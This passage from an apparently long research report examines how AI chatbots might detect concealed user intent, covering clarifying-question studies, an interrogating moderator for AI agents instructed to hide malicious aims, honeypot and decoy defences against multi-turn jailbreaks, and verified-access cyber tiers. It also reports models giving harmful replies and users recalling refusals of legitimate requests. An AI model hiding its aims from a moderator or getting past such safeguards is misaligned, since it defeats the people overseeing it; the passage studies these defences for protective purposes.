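None of these experiments observed what a real person planned to do with an answer. In OpenSafeIntent, a language model wrote the purposes into the prompts. Ferrao and colleagues' annotators inferred intent from the text alone, and Yuan and colleagues had a model do the same. Kumar and colleagues invented their users, while Holmov and colleagues studied the model's own estimate, whether or not it was right. In these studies, "malicious" therefore describes text that expresses or implies a harmful purpose.

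A system that scores well can recognise intent when it is visible in the words. This is useful against careless users, and it protects honest ones whose vocabulary sounds alarming. But when a fraudster copies an honest user's prompt, the words don't reveal the fraud, and "safe" is the correct label for the text.

The dual-use prompts come closest to this situation, but they have no real sender, so a model's guess about the sender's plans can't be right or wrong. The benchmark therefore treats a bounded answer as the right response, which is what a company would give if it had learned nothing about the user. To measure how well a system discovers concealed intent, researchers would need people with different, known purposes who send the same request and gain by hiding what they want. The system would also need evidence beyond the request, which it might get by asking a question or making an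 offer and observing the response.

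## Experiments in which the system tests the user

A probe is a question or offer that a company uses to see how a user responds. The most familiar kind is a clarifying question. If someone asks how to impersonate a celebrity on social media, a chatbot can ask why. An honest user can then clear up a misunderstanding, while a malicious user has to admit their intent, lie about it or leave the conversation.

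### What honest users gain by explaining

In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) measured how much an explanation helps honest users. They collected 398 requests that sound harmful and gave each an innocent purpose. For example, the person asking about impersonation is taking a marketing course. For each request, they wrote a checklist of about 18 pieces of harmless information that would serve the purpose. They then tested 14 models in 5,970 simulated conversations, with another language model playing the user. Some simulated users explained their purpose after the first reply, while others only protested, reworded the request or made remarks such as "I see".

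| What the simulated user did | Share of the checklist supplied, from the worst model to the best |
|---|---|
| Sent the request alone | 10.5% to 37.6% |
| Stated the purpose in the first message | 25.2% to 72.1% |
| Sent several messages, including an explanation | 37.0% to 75.2% |
| Sent several messages without an explanation | 15.3% to 49.6% |

The models could have given more useful information than they did. Replies to a plain explanation covered 16 percentage points more of the checklist than a model's average reply, while replies to a protest covered 7 points less.

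Explanations also led to more harmful replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a harmful first reply in 7.9% of conversations, and at least one harmful reply in 12.2% of conversations that included an explanation. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the figures were 9.4% and 65.0%. Part of the increase occurs because longer conversations have more chances for a harmful reply. But Qwen3-Next-80B's average harm score, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose by 2.4 with an explanation and by 1.8 without one.

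This experiment included only honest users by design, so it can't show whether explanations distinguish honest users from malicious ones. A fraudster who copied the student's explanation would get the same replies, including the harmful ones.

Other research on clarifying questions also tends to assume that the user wants to be understood. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores models on whether they ask the right question at the right time and stop once the user's meaning is clear. That skill saves honest users time, but a user who is hiding a purpose will lie even when the question is well chosen.

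### Answers that a malicious user can't easily give

The answer to "Why do you want to know?" is cheap talk. It is better to ask for something that honest users already have, that the company can check, and that would cost a malicious user more than the 38 she gains by passing for honest. Publishing a string on a server, as described earlier, can meet all three conditions.

Many requests for evidence help very little in telling honest users from dishonest ones, because a dishonest user can fake the evidence almost as quickly as an honest user can supply it. Suppose the chatbot asks the man worried about his mother to paste in the messages she received from the trading platform. He can do this in a minute, but a fraudster can write similar messages in not much longer.

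The question may still be worth asking, because the chatbot can then assess those particular messages instead of explaining how scams work in general. The man finds out what he wanted to know, and the fraudster gets comments on a message she wrote herself. Safer tasks of this kind worked well in the tests by Uppaal and colleagues, although a fraudster could keep submitting drafts until the chatbot found nothing suspicious.

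### Interrogating AI agents

How someone answers questions may reveal more about their intent than what they claim. *Moderation by Interrogation* (Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on simulated members of Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post instead of people. The paper's moderator, Bot-Mod, considers five aims an agent might have: genuine discussion, disguised advertising, pushing a political agenda, getting others to reveal private information such as passwords, and spam.

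Bot-Mod reads an agent's post and gives each aim a starting probability. It then asks up to three questions:

- how the agent went about choosing where to post, which it probably hasn't prepared for
- which links it has shared, and in which threads
- whether Bot-Mod is wrong to think that the agent serves some outside goal.

After each answer, a language model works out how probable that wording would be if the agent had each of the five aims. Bot-Mod then applies a version of Bayes' rule, raising the probability of the aims that best predict the answer. It stops early if the probability that the agent is malicious is at least 98% or at most 2%. At the end, it flags the agent if the four malicious aims have a combined probability of at least 50%.

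Three small open models played the agents, following secret instructions that GPT-5 wrote. Under these instructions, the malicious agents had to hide their aims. Bot-Mod caught 67% of the malicious agents and wrongly flagged 9% of the honest ones. In communities that Al-Lawati and colleagues had not used to tune the system, it caught 58% and wrongly flagged 7%.

The questions helped Bot-Mod catch more malicious agents, but they also raised its false alarm rate, so a flag was no stronger as evidence than it was without them. Using the post alone, Bot-Mod wrongly flagged 6.6% of honest agents, and its F1 score implies that it caught about 53% of malicious ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 8. With the questions, the ratio was about 7.

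The company in the running example should still give everyone the bounded answer, whether they pass or fail Bot-Mod's interrogation. Passing cuts the odds of malice by a factor of about 2.8, but the company needs a factor of 6.6 before it gives a full answer. Failing raises the odds by a factor of about 7, but the company needs a factor of 14 before it refuses.

Al-Lawati and colleagues also told malicious agents to act benign if a moderator questioned them. Bot-Mod then caught 71% of them, up from 67% without the instruction. The researchers attribute this to the fact that an agent that suddenly protests its innocence no longer sounds like an ordinary participant. A language model that only read and judged the same answers fell from 64% to 53%, because it accepted the agents' claims of innocence.

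This is encouraging, but the instruction was crude. The agents didn't know how Bot-Mod scored their answers and couldn't practise against it. The method also relies on one language model predicting how another would write if it had a certain aim, which may not work for people.

The request for links was the least useful question, and dropping it barely changed the results. This is unsurprising, since Bot-Mod scores only the wording of the answer and does not check the links. Evidence that is requested but never checked is cheap talk, so an agent that invents a plausible link can do as well as one that gives a real link.

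### Offering bait

An AI system can test a user by making an offer, without asking about motives. In computer security, a honeypot is a decoy system that looks worth attacking, so that defenders can watch whoever attacks it. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (Wu, Wang and Liao, 2025) applies this idea to conversations in which someone tries to get harmful help from a chatbot over several messages.

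When a message arrives, the system assigns it to one of thirteen sensitive subjects and estimates how far along the user is in a possible plan. The chatbot writes a reply, and a filter rewrites any part that someone could act on. A second model, trained to write bait, then adds a follow-up question that hints at further, riskier help but contains no usable detail. The user's next message shows whether they pursue the hint, ignore it or grow suspicious. Another language model judges whether that message reveals a dangerous aim, and the system blocks the user once it has enough evidence.

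For the question about investment scams, the chatbot might list some warning signs and then ask whether the user would rather know how victims get their money back or how scammers keep them paying. The man worried about his mother would probably choose the first, but he might choose the second, since it could explain why she won't stop.

Wu and colleagues use language models as judges to score the bait on feasibility and attractiveness. The feasibility score runs from 0 for general information to 1 for a reply that someone could use to do harm. The attractiveness score runs from 0 if the user clearly follows the bait to 1 if the user ignores or suspects it, so a lower score means more attractive bait. Low scores are good on both measures, and the system averaged 0.075 for feasibility and 0.082 for attractiveness.

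They propose to combine the scores with a harmonic mean:

honeypot utility = 2 × attractiveness × feasibility ÷ (attractiveness + feasibility)

This formula has a serious flaw. A dull, harmless question that every attacker ignores scores 1 for attractiveness and 0 for feasibility, so its combined score is 0, the best possible. The two scores are more informative separately.

In the main experiment, an automated program attacked GPT-4o using a public set of harmful conversations. The full system defended successfully in 98% of cases, compared with 20% for GPT-4o's own safeguards. But the data contained no benign conversations, so a system that blocked everyone would have scored 100%. Wu and colleagues write in their summary that the method preserves the experience of benign users, but this experiment gives no evidence for that. It also doesn't separate the effect of the bait from that of the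 filter, which could have prevented much of the harm without revealing anything about intent. They call the paper a very simple preprint and promise larger tests.

### Deceiving users who already look suspicious

*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses deception at a later stage. The system answers the user normally unless it judges that a message looks harmful, in which case four language-model agents take over. One delays and gives vague replies. Another writes long, technical-sounding replies that seem to bring the attacker close to success but contain nothing usable. A third records the attacker's behaviour, and the last adjusts what the others do.

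HoneyTrap therefore relies on an earlier judgement of intent. Its deception wastes the time and computing power of users judged suspicious. Unlike the equal burdens discussed earlier, this burden falls more heavily on malicious users, but only if those judgements are mostly right.

Li and colleagues tested the defence with 100 attack dialogues of three to ten turns on four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old. An attack counted as successful if judges scored any reply at least 4 on a harm scale from 1 to 5. Between 6% and 14% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model, compared with between 11% and 26% under the best rival defence for each model.

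Li and colleagues also report that HoneyTrap misled attackers in 53% to 67% of dialogues. They count a dialogue if at least one reply received a harm score of exactly 2, which they treat as the sign of a misleading reply. The score is based on the text of the replies, so a dialogue can count even if the attacker didn't believe them.

To check the effect on honest users, the researchers ran 100 ordinary dialogues on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding. The average helpfulness scores were between 7.1 and 8.4, apparently out of 10. Li and colleagues conclude that HoneyTrap does not damage normal conversations, but they give no scores for the same models without it. The dialogues also leave out the honest users most likely to suffer, those whose questions sound like attacks. In one attack dialogue, the system's estimate of malice rose from 0.09 to 0.55 by the third message. In that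 message the user asked only whether we should learn from leaders whose impairments had affected their decisions, which a history student could easily ask.

### How many of the people who take the bait are malicious

These experiments used programs and prepared dialogues as attackers, and language models or standard test questions in place of honest users. None involved people with something to gain, so the results don't show how often real fraudsters, or real people worried about fraud, would take a given bait. They also provide little evidence about attackers who know what to look for, and traps tend to stop working once they are known. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an automated attacker correctly identified decoy computer systems 97% of the time when its prompt contained clues for spotting them, and 19% of the time without the clues.

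When few users are malicious, most of those who take even a good bait can be honest. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 users are malicious, and that 60% of malicious users take the bait but only 5% of honest users do. Then 60 malicious users and 495 honest ones take it, so only 10.8% of those who take the bait are malicious.

A company could respond by using several probes and acting only against users who take all of them. The table assumes the probes are independent, meaning that taking one does not make a user of a given type more likely to take another.

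| Number of probes | Malicious users who take all of them (of 100) | Honest users who take all of them (of 9,900) | Share of these users who are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 495 | 10.8% |
| 2 | 36 | 25 | 59% |
| 3 | 22 | 1 | 95% |

With two probes, most of the people who take both are malicious, but 64 of the 100 malicious users go undetected. With a third probe, the evidence against users who take all three is strong, but 78 malicious users go undetected.

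It is also generous to assume that users' responses to the two baits are independent. An honest user may take the first bait for a lasting reason, such as a job investigating fraud, and would then take the second too. A careful fraudster would decline both. If exactly the same people take both baits, the second adds no information and the share stays at 10.8%.

In the running example, taking one bait raises the odds of malice to about 1 to 8, just short of the 1 to 7 at which refusal becomes better than a bounded answer. Taking two independent baits justifies refusal. If the company refuses the users who take both, then among 1,000 users it prevents 180 units of harm and reduces honest users' payoffs by about 17, so the total payoff rises from 6,430 to about 6,590. The gain is small because the bounded answer was already preventing most of the harm.

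The company could gain more by rewarding users who decline the bait. If a user declines three independent baits, the odds of malice fall to about 1 to 1,300, low enough to justify a full answer. Giving full answers to these users and bounded answers to the rest would raise the total by about 1,300. But this works only while malicious users take each bait at least half the time. Once they learn to decline, they get full answers, and the company does much worse than if it had never run the test. Suspecting users who fail a concealed probe is therefore safer than trusting those who pass it.

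### Deception, entrapment and lost trust

Even if these tests work, some people will object that a company shouldn't deceive its users. HoneyTrap gives replies that only appear to help, and Wu and colleagues want their filter to give an attacker the impression of a partial answer. A defender can fairly reply that someone planning a fraud has no right to honest help with it, but the system also deceives honest users whom it suspects by mistake.

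*HoneyRoute* (Jin, 2026) describes a system that sends suspicious requests to a decoy model without telling the user. At first it misrouted 30% of legitimate security research, and a later correction cut this to 3.3%. One version of the decoy agreed with the real model on 93% of benign requests, so a misrouted researcher might lose little. But a version that added a fake password or similar bait to every reply agreed on only 8%. A researcher who trusts a false answer may waste days on it, whereas after a refusal they would at least know to look elsewhere.

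A probe does not have to involve a lie. The question about recovering money or keeping victims paying offers two subjects on which the chatbot can give a safe answer. The company doesn't mention its other purpose for offering the choice, but it tells the user nothing false. We think the difference between withholding a purpose and lying matters, and that companies should prefer probes they would be willing to follow through on.

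These experiments can be criticized as entrapment, because bait can create the interest it is meant to detect. In American criminal law, a defendant can plead entrapment if officials induced a crime that he was not already disposed to commit. The usual answer is that giving someone an opportunity differs from pressing them to take it. The objection is also weaker here because a chatbot company isn't a court, and receiving a limited answer is hardly a punishment.

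This answer is convincing when the system makes a single, neutral offer and the consequences of accepting it are mild. It is weaker when the system keeps making the offer more tempting, since a curious person may follow a hint toward something they would never have thought of on their own. It fails if the company bans people or reports them to the police for accepting a single offer, because in the calculation above, 89% of the people it punished would be honest.

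Lost trust could do more damage than either, because it also affects users who are never tested. If people believe any follow-up question may be a trap, they will answer real clarifying questions less openly. Yet experiments by Zheng and colleagues suggest that honest users get much better help when they explain themselves.

Banks' hidden fraud checks mostly watch what customers do, while a chatbot that sets traps turns its own offers of help into tests. A company therefore can't assume that users will accept the traps because bank customers accept the checks. In the running example, refusing users who take two baits gains about 163. If suspicion of being tested made each honest user's answer worth just 0.2 less, the loss would be 198, and the company would do better to stop testing.

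## Studies of whom burdens deter and what users accept

A company that attaches a burden to its full answers needs to know whom the burden will deter, and theory doesn't settle this. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2018), in *Take-up and Targeting*, describe two opposing predictions about people eligible for a public benefit. Standard economic theory, including Nichols and Zeckhauser's model, suggests that barriers to applying deter people who are relatively well off. Behavioural theory predicts that barriers deter the people who need help most. Economists have tested these predictions in field experiments, where real people decided whether a benefit was worth the trouble. The experiments concern need rather than malice, so they are indirect evidence about AI users.

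### When a small burden sorts people well

Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Targeting*, worked with an Indonesian programme that pays poor families an average of $130 a year for six years. The government wants to reach roughly the poorest 5% of households. Because it can't easily observe what households consume, it uses an asset test of about 30 questions on things like the roof of the house and whether the family owns a motorbike.

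The researchers randomly divided 400 villages into two equal groups. In one, officials followed their usual procedure of listing households that might qualify, interviewing them at home and enrolling those that passed. In the other, people had to travel to a registration site and queue to take the same test. Applying cost a household about $1.70 on average, counting travel and lost time.

A survey firm recorded the consumption of about ten households in each village before anyone there had heard of the programme, so the researchers could see how well off later applicants really were.

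| Household's position, from poorest to richest | Share that applied |
|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 61% |
| Middle | 39% |
| 75th percentile | 21% |
| 95th percentile | 10% |

Poorer households were much more likely to apply, and the money reached more of them. Among the poorest 5%, 16% received the benefit in villages where people had to apply, compared with 7% under the usual procedure. In the richer half of the population, where nobody should have received it, the figures were 1% and 2.5%. Recipients' consumption was 21% lower on average in the villages with applications. (The gap shrank to 11%, and was no longer statistically significant, when the researchers compared villages within the same area, but a follow-up survey with many more recipients put it at 18 to 19%.)

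Alatas and colleagues attribute most of this sorting to the asset test that followed the application. Richer households expected to fail it, so they didn't apply. Before registration opened, organisers held meetings to explain that the programme was for the very poor and to give examples of the questions.

This explanation is plausible, but the arithmetic doesn't fully support it. A household in the middle of the distribution had a 3.6% chance of passing. Six years of payments come to $780, so the chance was worth about $28, far more than the $1.70 it cost to apply. Many such households still didn't apply. They may have cared little about money that was years away, underestimated their chances or simply disliked applying. To account for this, the study's model includes a psychological cost of applying. A company that considers only the time and money a burden takes could therefore misjudge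 how many people it will deter.

In Kenya, a small burden sorted people by whether they would use a product. Dupas, Hoffmann and colleagues (2016) studied free chlorine solution for treating drinking water in *Targeting health subsidies through a non-price mechanism*. Some households accept free solution and never use it, which wastes money, but charging for it can exclude poor families who would use it. The researchers gave households vouchers to redeem for the solution every month. The vouchers screened out 88% of the households that would have accepted the solution without using it, but few that would have used it, according to *Improving the Targeting of Preventive Health Subsidies through Vouchers in Western Kenya*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs such experiments.

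The people who stayed away in these two experiments had so little to gain that even a trivial burden could outweigh it. A richer Indonesian household would probably fail the test, and a Kenyan family that didn't intend to treat its water had no use for another bottle. A company could likewise expect a short form or a delay to deter idly curious users, but a fraudster who wants a working script has more to gain.

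### Honest people who stay away

Burdens also deterred people the benefit was meant for. In Indonesia, 39% of households at the 5th percentile did not apply. Most of the poorest households that did apply failed the asset test, which is inaccurate, so 84% of the poorest 5% received nothing. The usual procedure did worse only because officials overlooked so many poor households. Alatas and colleagues estimated that if officials had tested everyone, recipients would have been richer on average than under the application scheme, but they found some evidence that fewer of the very poor would have missed out.

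A heavier burden did not improve the sorting. The researchers randomly placed registration sites an average of either 0.27 or 1.83 kilometres from people's homes. The closer sites raised the share of households that applied by 5.8 percentage points. The extra distance seemed to deter rich and poor households alike, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference. Requiring both spouses to attend had little effect because anyone who came alone could easily get an exemption letter.

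Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's experiment, published in 2019, tested the effect of reducing an existing burden. They studied 30,000 elderly Americans who were probably eligible for SNAP, the federal food assistance programme, but had not enrolled. One group received a message that they were likely to be eligible, another received the message and an offer of help with the application, and a control group received neither. Within nine months, 6% of the control group enrolled, compared with 11% of those who received only the message and 18% of those who were also offered help.

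The people who enrolled because of the message or the help received lower benefits and were less sick than the average person who enrolled without either. The barriers had therefore sorted people by need to some extent, as standard theory predicts. But Finkelstein and Notowidigdo consider the results consistent with the possibility that needier people have more difficulty acting in their own interest, and they don't conclude that the people who stayed away had little to gain. If needier people do have this difficulty, someone's failure to apply is weak evidence about how much the benefit would help them.

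For every 18 people who enrolled with information and help, only 6 would have enrolled without them. The other 12 were probably eligible, and they wanted the benefit enough to claim it once someone made that easier. More than four in five people in the group offered the most help still didn't enroll.

Low take-up would be a serious problem for an AI company, because honest users who never apply gain nothing from the scheme. In the running example, if 18% of the 990 honest users obtained the full answer, they would gain at most 535 over the bounded answer, and if 6% did, at most 178. A single malicious user who obtained it would cause 1,950 of extra harm. Take-up of food assistance among elderly people is a poor guide to how many software engineers would fill in a form, but the calculation shows why a company should count the honest users who never apply as well as those it rejects. The company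 could also copy the cheapest part of the American experiment by telling users that a full answer exists and how to qualify for it.

### Why malicious users would respond differently

None of the participants in the three field experiments resembled the fraudster in the running example. Willingness to queue is useful evidence for a benefits agency that wants to reach the people who value its help most. The same kind of evidence would mislead the AI company, because its malicious users gain 38 from the full answer while honest ones gain only 3.

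The Indonesian design nevertheless suggests how a burden could deter people with a lot to gain: add a check that they will probably fail, which lowers their expected gain from applying. Suppose the company checks everyone who asks for the full answer and gives the bounded answer to anyone who fails. If 99% of honest users pass but only 5% of malicious ones do, a malicious user's expected gain from applying is 0.05 × 38 = 1.9, and an honest user's is 0.99 × 3 = 2.97. If each application carries a burden of 2, only honest users will apply.

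This works only if honest users pass at least 12.7 times as often as malicious ones, the same ratio a deposit requires. The automated interrogator Bot-Mod passed honest agents about 2.8 times as often as malicious ones.

Even with a good enough check, the burden may not be worth having. The totals below use the same population as before.

| Scheme | Total for 1,000 requesters |
|---|---|
| Bounded answer for all | 6,430 |
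| Check with no burden, one attempt each | 8,395 |
| Check with no burden, 20 attempts by each malicious user | −3,139 |
| Check with a burden of 2 per attempt | 7,390 |

If everyone can apply only once, the company does better without the burden, which costs honest users 1,980 and prevents only 975 of harm. But a malicious user who can open new accounts may keep trying. If her attempts are independent, she has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. The burden prevents this because each attempt costs her more than she can expect to gain. A small burden is therefore most useful when added to a good check that people could otherwise keep retaking.

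Indonesian officials visited the homes of about 63% of the applicants who had passed the asset test based on their answers at the registration site. They repeated the test, and around a third of these households failed. Some may have understated what they owned when they registered, while others may have failed because the test was inaccurate. Such a check would be hard for an AI company to build, because it has no way to inspect a user's plan as an official can inspect a roof or a motorbike.

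The experiment would also be hard to repeat with AI users because there is no measure of intent. A company could easily impose a delay on a random half of its users and count how many gave up, but it wouldn't know which of them were malicious. The researchers in Indonesia knew from their earlier survey which of the people who gave up were rich or poor. Without similar information about intent, the company couldn't tell whether a fall in requests meant that it had deterred fraudsters, honest users or both.

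### Postage for email

Email offers a closer comparison, because the burden is supposed to keep spammers out. Dwork and Naor proposed in 1992 that senders should have to spend computing time on each message. Laurie and Clayton calculated in 2004 how requiring enough computing time to stop spammers would affect ordinary senders.

Suppose a spammer earns £200 from a million emails, or 0.02p each, and an hour of computing costs 1p in electricity. To make spam unprofitable, the puzzle that the sender's computer must solve for each email has to take at least 72 seconds. This burden grows with the number of messages, so it also falls on honest bulk senders. Someone who writes 20 emails a day would hardly notice 24 minutes of computing in the background, but a school that writes to 2,000 parents would need 40 hours on one computer.

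The problem is worse if the spammer uses hijacked computers, because he pays nothing for electricity. With 1,000 of them, he could solve 1.2 million 72-second puzzles in a day. To limit him to 10,000 emails a day, each puzzle would have to take 2.4 hours. An ordinary person with one computer could then send only ten emails a day.

A puzzle of this kind sorts senders by how much computing power they have per message, and a criminal may have far more than the school does. The bonds that Loder and colleagues proposed avoid this weakness, because the recipient returns the money if the message was welcome. An AI company that requires users to spend time, computing power or money should likewise consider who can get these most easily, since it may well be organised fraudsters.

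### How people react to refusals and partial answers

The company's scheme also affects honest users, who can leave if they dislike it. *Let Them Down Easy!*, the role-playing study by Zheng and colleagues, had participants play users with different motives and then rate one of five kinds of reply on scales from 1 to 7. A participant who asked about high-return investment strategies, for example, might play a financial adviser preparing a seminar or a fraudster planning a Ponzi scheme.

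| Kind of reply | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Partial answer | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Flat refusal | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

These averages are a rough check on the running example, which values a bounded answer at 7 and a full one at 10. If a rating of 1, "not at all helpful", counts as zero, partial answers were about 68% as helpful as full ones, close to the example's 70%. The agreement is partly luck, because many of the questions were harmless, such as one about the benefits of a balanced diet, and the partial answers were deliberately vague. A bounded answer might be worthless to a penetration tester who needs one specific detail, but enough for the man worried about his mother if he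 needs only the warning signs.

More troublingly, participants rated partial answers slightly more transparent than refusals that gave a reason, even though the partial answers concealed their omissions. A company could therefore make its users happier by concealing what it withholds, and it could not tell from satisfaction scores that it was misleading them.

Zheng and colleagues also report that people reacted more negatively to refusals when they had a malicious motive than when they had a benign one. If true, this would suggest that refusals burden malicious users more, but the analysis can't support the claim. Each participant saw either full answers to benign questions and refusals of malicious ones, or the reverse. The statistical model is meant to separate the effect of which arrangement a participant saw from the effect of combining a refusal with a malicious motive. But the motive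 and the kind of reply together determine the arrangement, so no amount of data from this design could separate the two effects.

The combined effects are still meaningful, and they suggest the opposite, that refusals disappointed participants in benign roles slightly more than those in malicious roles. Based on the sums of the published coefficients, a partial answer lowered the helpfulness rating by about 1.6 points for participants with a benign motive and 1.3 for those with a malicious one. A flat refusal lowered it by about 4.1 and 3.3 points, respectively.

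This doesn't mean that real fraudsters would mind refusals less than honest users do. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't confirm whether participants stayed in their roles, and the ethical ratings suggest that many didn't think hard about those roles. The type of reply explained 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found a response, while their assigned motive explained less than 0.1%. Participants apparently judged a chatbot mostly by whether it answered.

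### Which questions people think a chatbot should answer

Survey respondents who are told about the risk of misuse distinguish sharply between topics. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, asked 95 people about seven requests that an honest or a malicious person might send. They told respondents that refusing could turn away normal users and that responding could help malicious ones.

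| Request | Inclined to refuse | Unsure | Inclined to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common gaslighting tactics, to check whether someone is manipulating me | 12.6% | 37.9% | 49.5% |
| Common scam techniques, to find out whether my parents have been scammed | 13.7% | 32.6% | 53.7% |
| How scammers obtain personal information online, to prevent leaks | 14.7% | 28.4% | 56.9% |
| How a thief carried out a burglary in the news | 23.1% | 29.5% | 47.4% |
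| How hackers broke into a website in the news | 34.7% | 42.1% | 23.2% |
| How someone made a bomb in a school chemistry lab | 66.3% | 21.1% | 12.6% |
| Which pornographic websites to block for my child | 72.6% | 17.9% | 9.5% |

Only about half of respondents were inclined to answer the second request, though it is nearly the same as the one from the man worried about his mother, whom few people would refuse. The survey is too small to show whether a majority favours an answer, because with 95 respondents a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, even if the sample is representative. The results do show that people treat a question about scams very differently from one about bombs.

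The three requests with the fewest refusals all give a protective reason, while the requests about the burglary, the website and the bomb express only curiosity or give no reason. Respondents may therefore have given weight to the stated reason, although a malicious user could copy it. But the requests also differ in subject, and a protective reason did little to reduce refusals for the parent who wanted to block pornography. To isolate the effect of the reason, a survey would have to include requests on the same subject with and without it.

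Two thirds of the respondents also said that a chatbot had refused a request they considered legitimate. This figure relies on their own recollection and doesn't measure how often such refusals happen, but it suggests that many respondents had experienced one before they answered.

People who support answering a question may not be willing to bear a burden for the answer. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues asked people whether they would wait, put down a deposit or show identification to get a full answer. Nearly a third of respondents were unsure about the scam question. Some of them might have favoured a bounded answer, or a full one after a check on the user, but they could choose only between responding, refusing and staying neutral.

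## Evidence from deployed access schemes

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both checking who their users were before giving them full help with computer security. These schemes show which credentials, burdens and penalties companies are willing to impose, and some of the effects on honest users. They aren't experiments, because nobody knows the applicants' true intent.

OpenAI added its checks in stages. In 2025, it introduced an ID check for organisations that connect their own software to its models. The analyst Avivah Litan pointed out in IT Brew (2025) that this check verified the organisation, not its individual users. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme with automated identity checks. In April, it added tiers for people willing to do more to prove that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying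 New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing first gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. When Anthropic later expanded the project, it said that a general release would need safeguards strong and precise enough to prevent misuse, and that it knew of no developer that had built them. In October, it merged Glasswing with a separate programme for vetted security teams, as CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports.

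### Menus of models and safeguards

Both companies let everyone use a restricted version of their best models and give approved users a less restricted one. This is the menu from the running example, with a free bounded answer and a full answer that comes with conditions. Anthropic offers the same model to everyone as Claude Fable 5.1 and to approved users, with fewer blocks, as Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on its public models block most cyber work. People without approval can still ask those models to review code, patch known flaws or look for vulnerabilities in their own software.

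OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in its safety framework. When Astra launched in September, it would help the public with defensive tasks such as code review but not with writing exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI gave the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

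The table shows the tiers as they stood in October and November 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and several other models, but usually not on Astra |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model trained for security work |
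| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations, with a separate approval | A more capable model for finding and exploiting flaws |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident investigation and checking vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks as well |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | A small group of organisations | Tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |

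OpenAI tested how much its access tiers change what its models will do, using a set of advanced requests such as how to bypass a login or build a chain of exploits. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with its public safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0% under Daybreak Red. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model still refuses most of them.

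A malicious user who got into Blue would therefore gain very little on requests of this kind, while one who got into Red would get almost everything. This supports a strict check for Red and an easier one for Blue, similar to Wybitul's proposal to require stronger credentials for riskier answers. The test doesn't cover the ordinary work Blue is meant for, such as malware analysis, where approval may make a larger difference to both honest and malicious users.

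Anthropic tested its tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten challenges that involve planning and carrying out a multi-stage cyber operation. *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports the results.

| Access | Trials blocked, of 50 | Trials completed, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
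| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

Under Defense Access, every trial that was not blocked succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, a malicious user would have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The 57% figure may overstate the risk, because all four successes could have come from one easy challenge, and Anthropic might notice the user's blocked attempts and withdraw access.

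ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that in this test the model succeeded as often under Red Team Access as it does without safeguards, 67.6% of the time. Red Team Access still blocks some actions, such as deploying ransomware, but it blocked none of these trials. Once Anthropic has admitted a red team, its protection against misuse depends mostly on how well it judged the applicant and on what it can detect later. Neither company's test measures how well the company tells honest applicants from malicious ones.

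### What applicants have to show

An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. The check includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Applicants also need a physical security key, a small device for signing in. An organisation applies through an administrator, and OpenAI may ask for evidence that it is trustworthy, including its security capabilities and the defensive work it plans to do.

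Anthropic asks applicants to its *Cyber Verification Program* for details of themselves and their organisation, a description of their security work, and a statement that they have the security controls their tier requires. Individual researchers may qualify for Defense Access if they have a record of reporting vulnerabilities. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days, though reviews for Red Team Access may take a few weeks. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for Specialized Access.

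These requirements differ a lot in how much they reveal about intent. A description of planned work is easy to copy, so on its own it is cheap talk. An ID is a credential, but it shows only who the applicant is. A record of reported vulnerabilities is better evidence, because it takes skill and time to build and the affected software companies can confirm it. But a malicious researcher may also have one, because she built it to gain access or because her intentions changed afterward.

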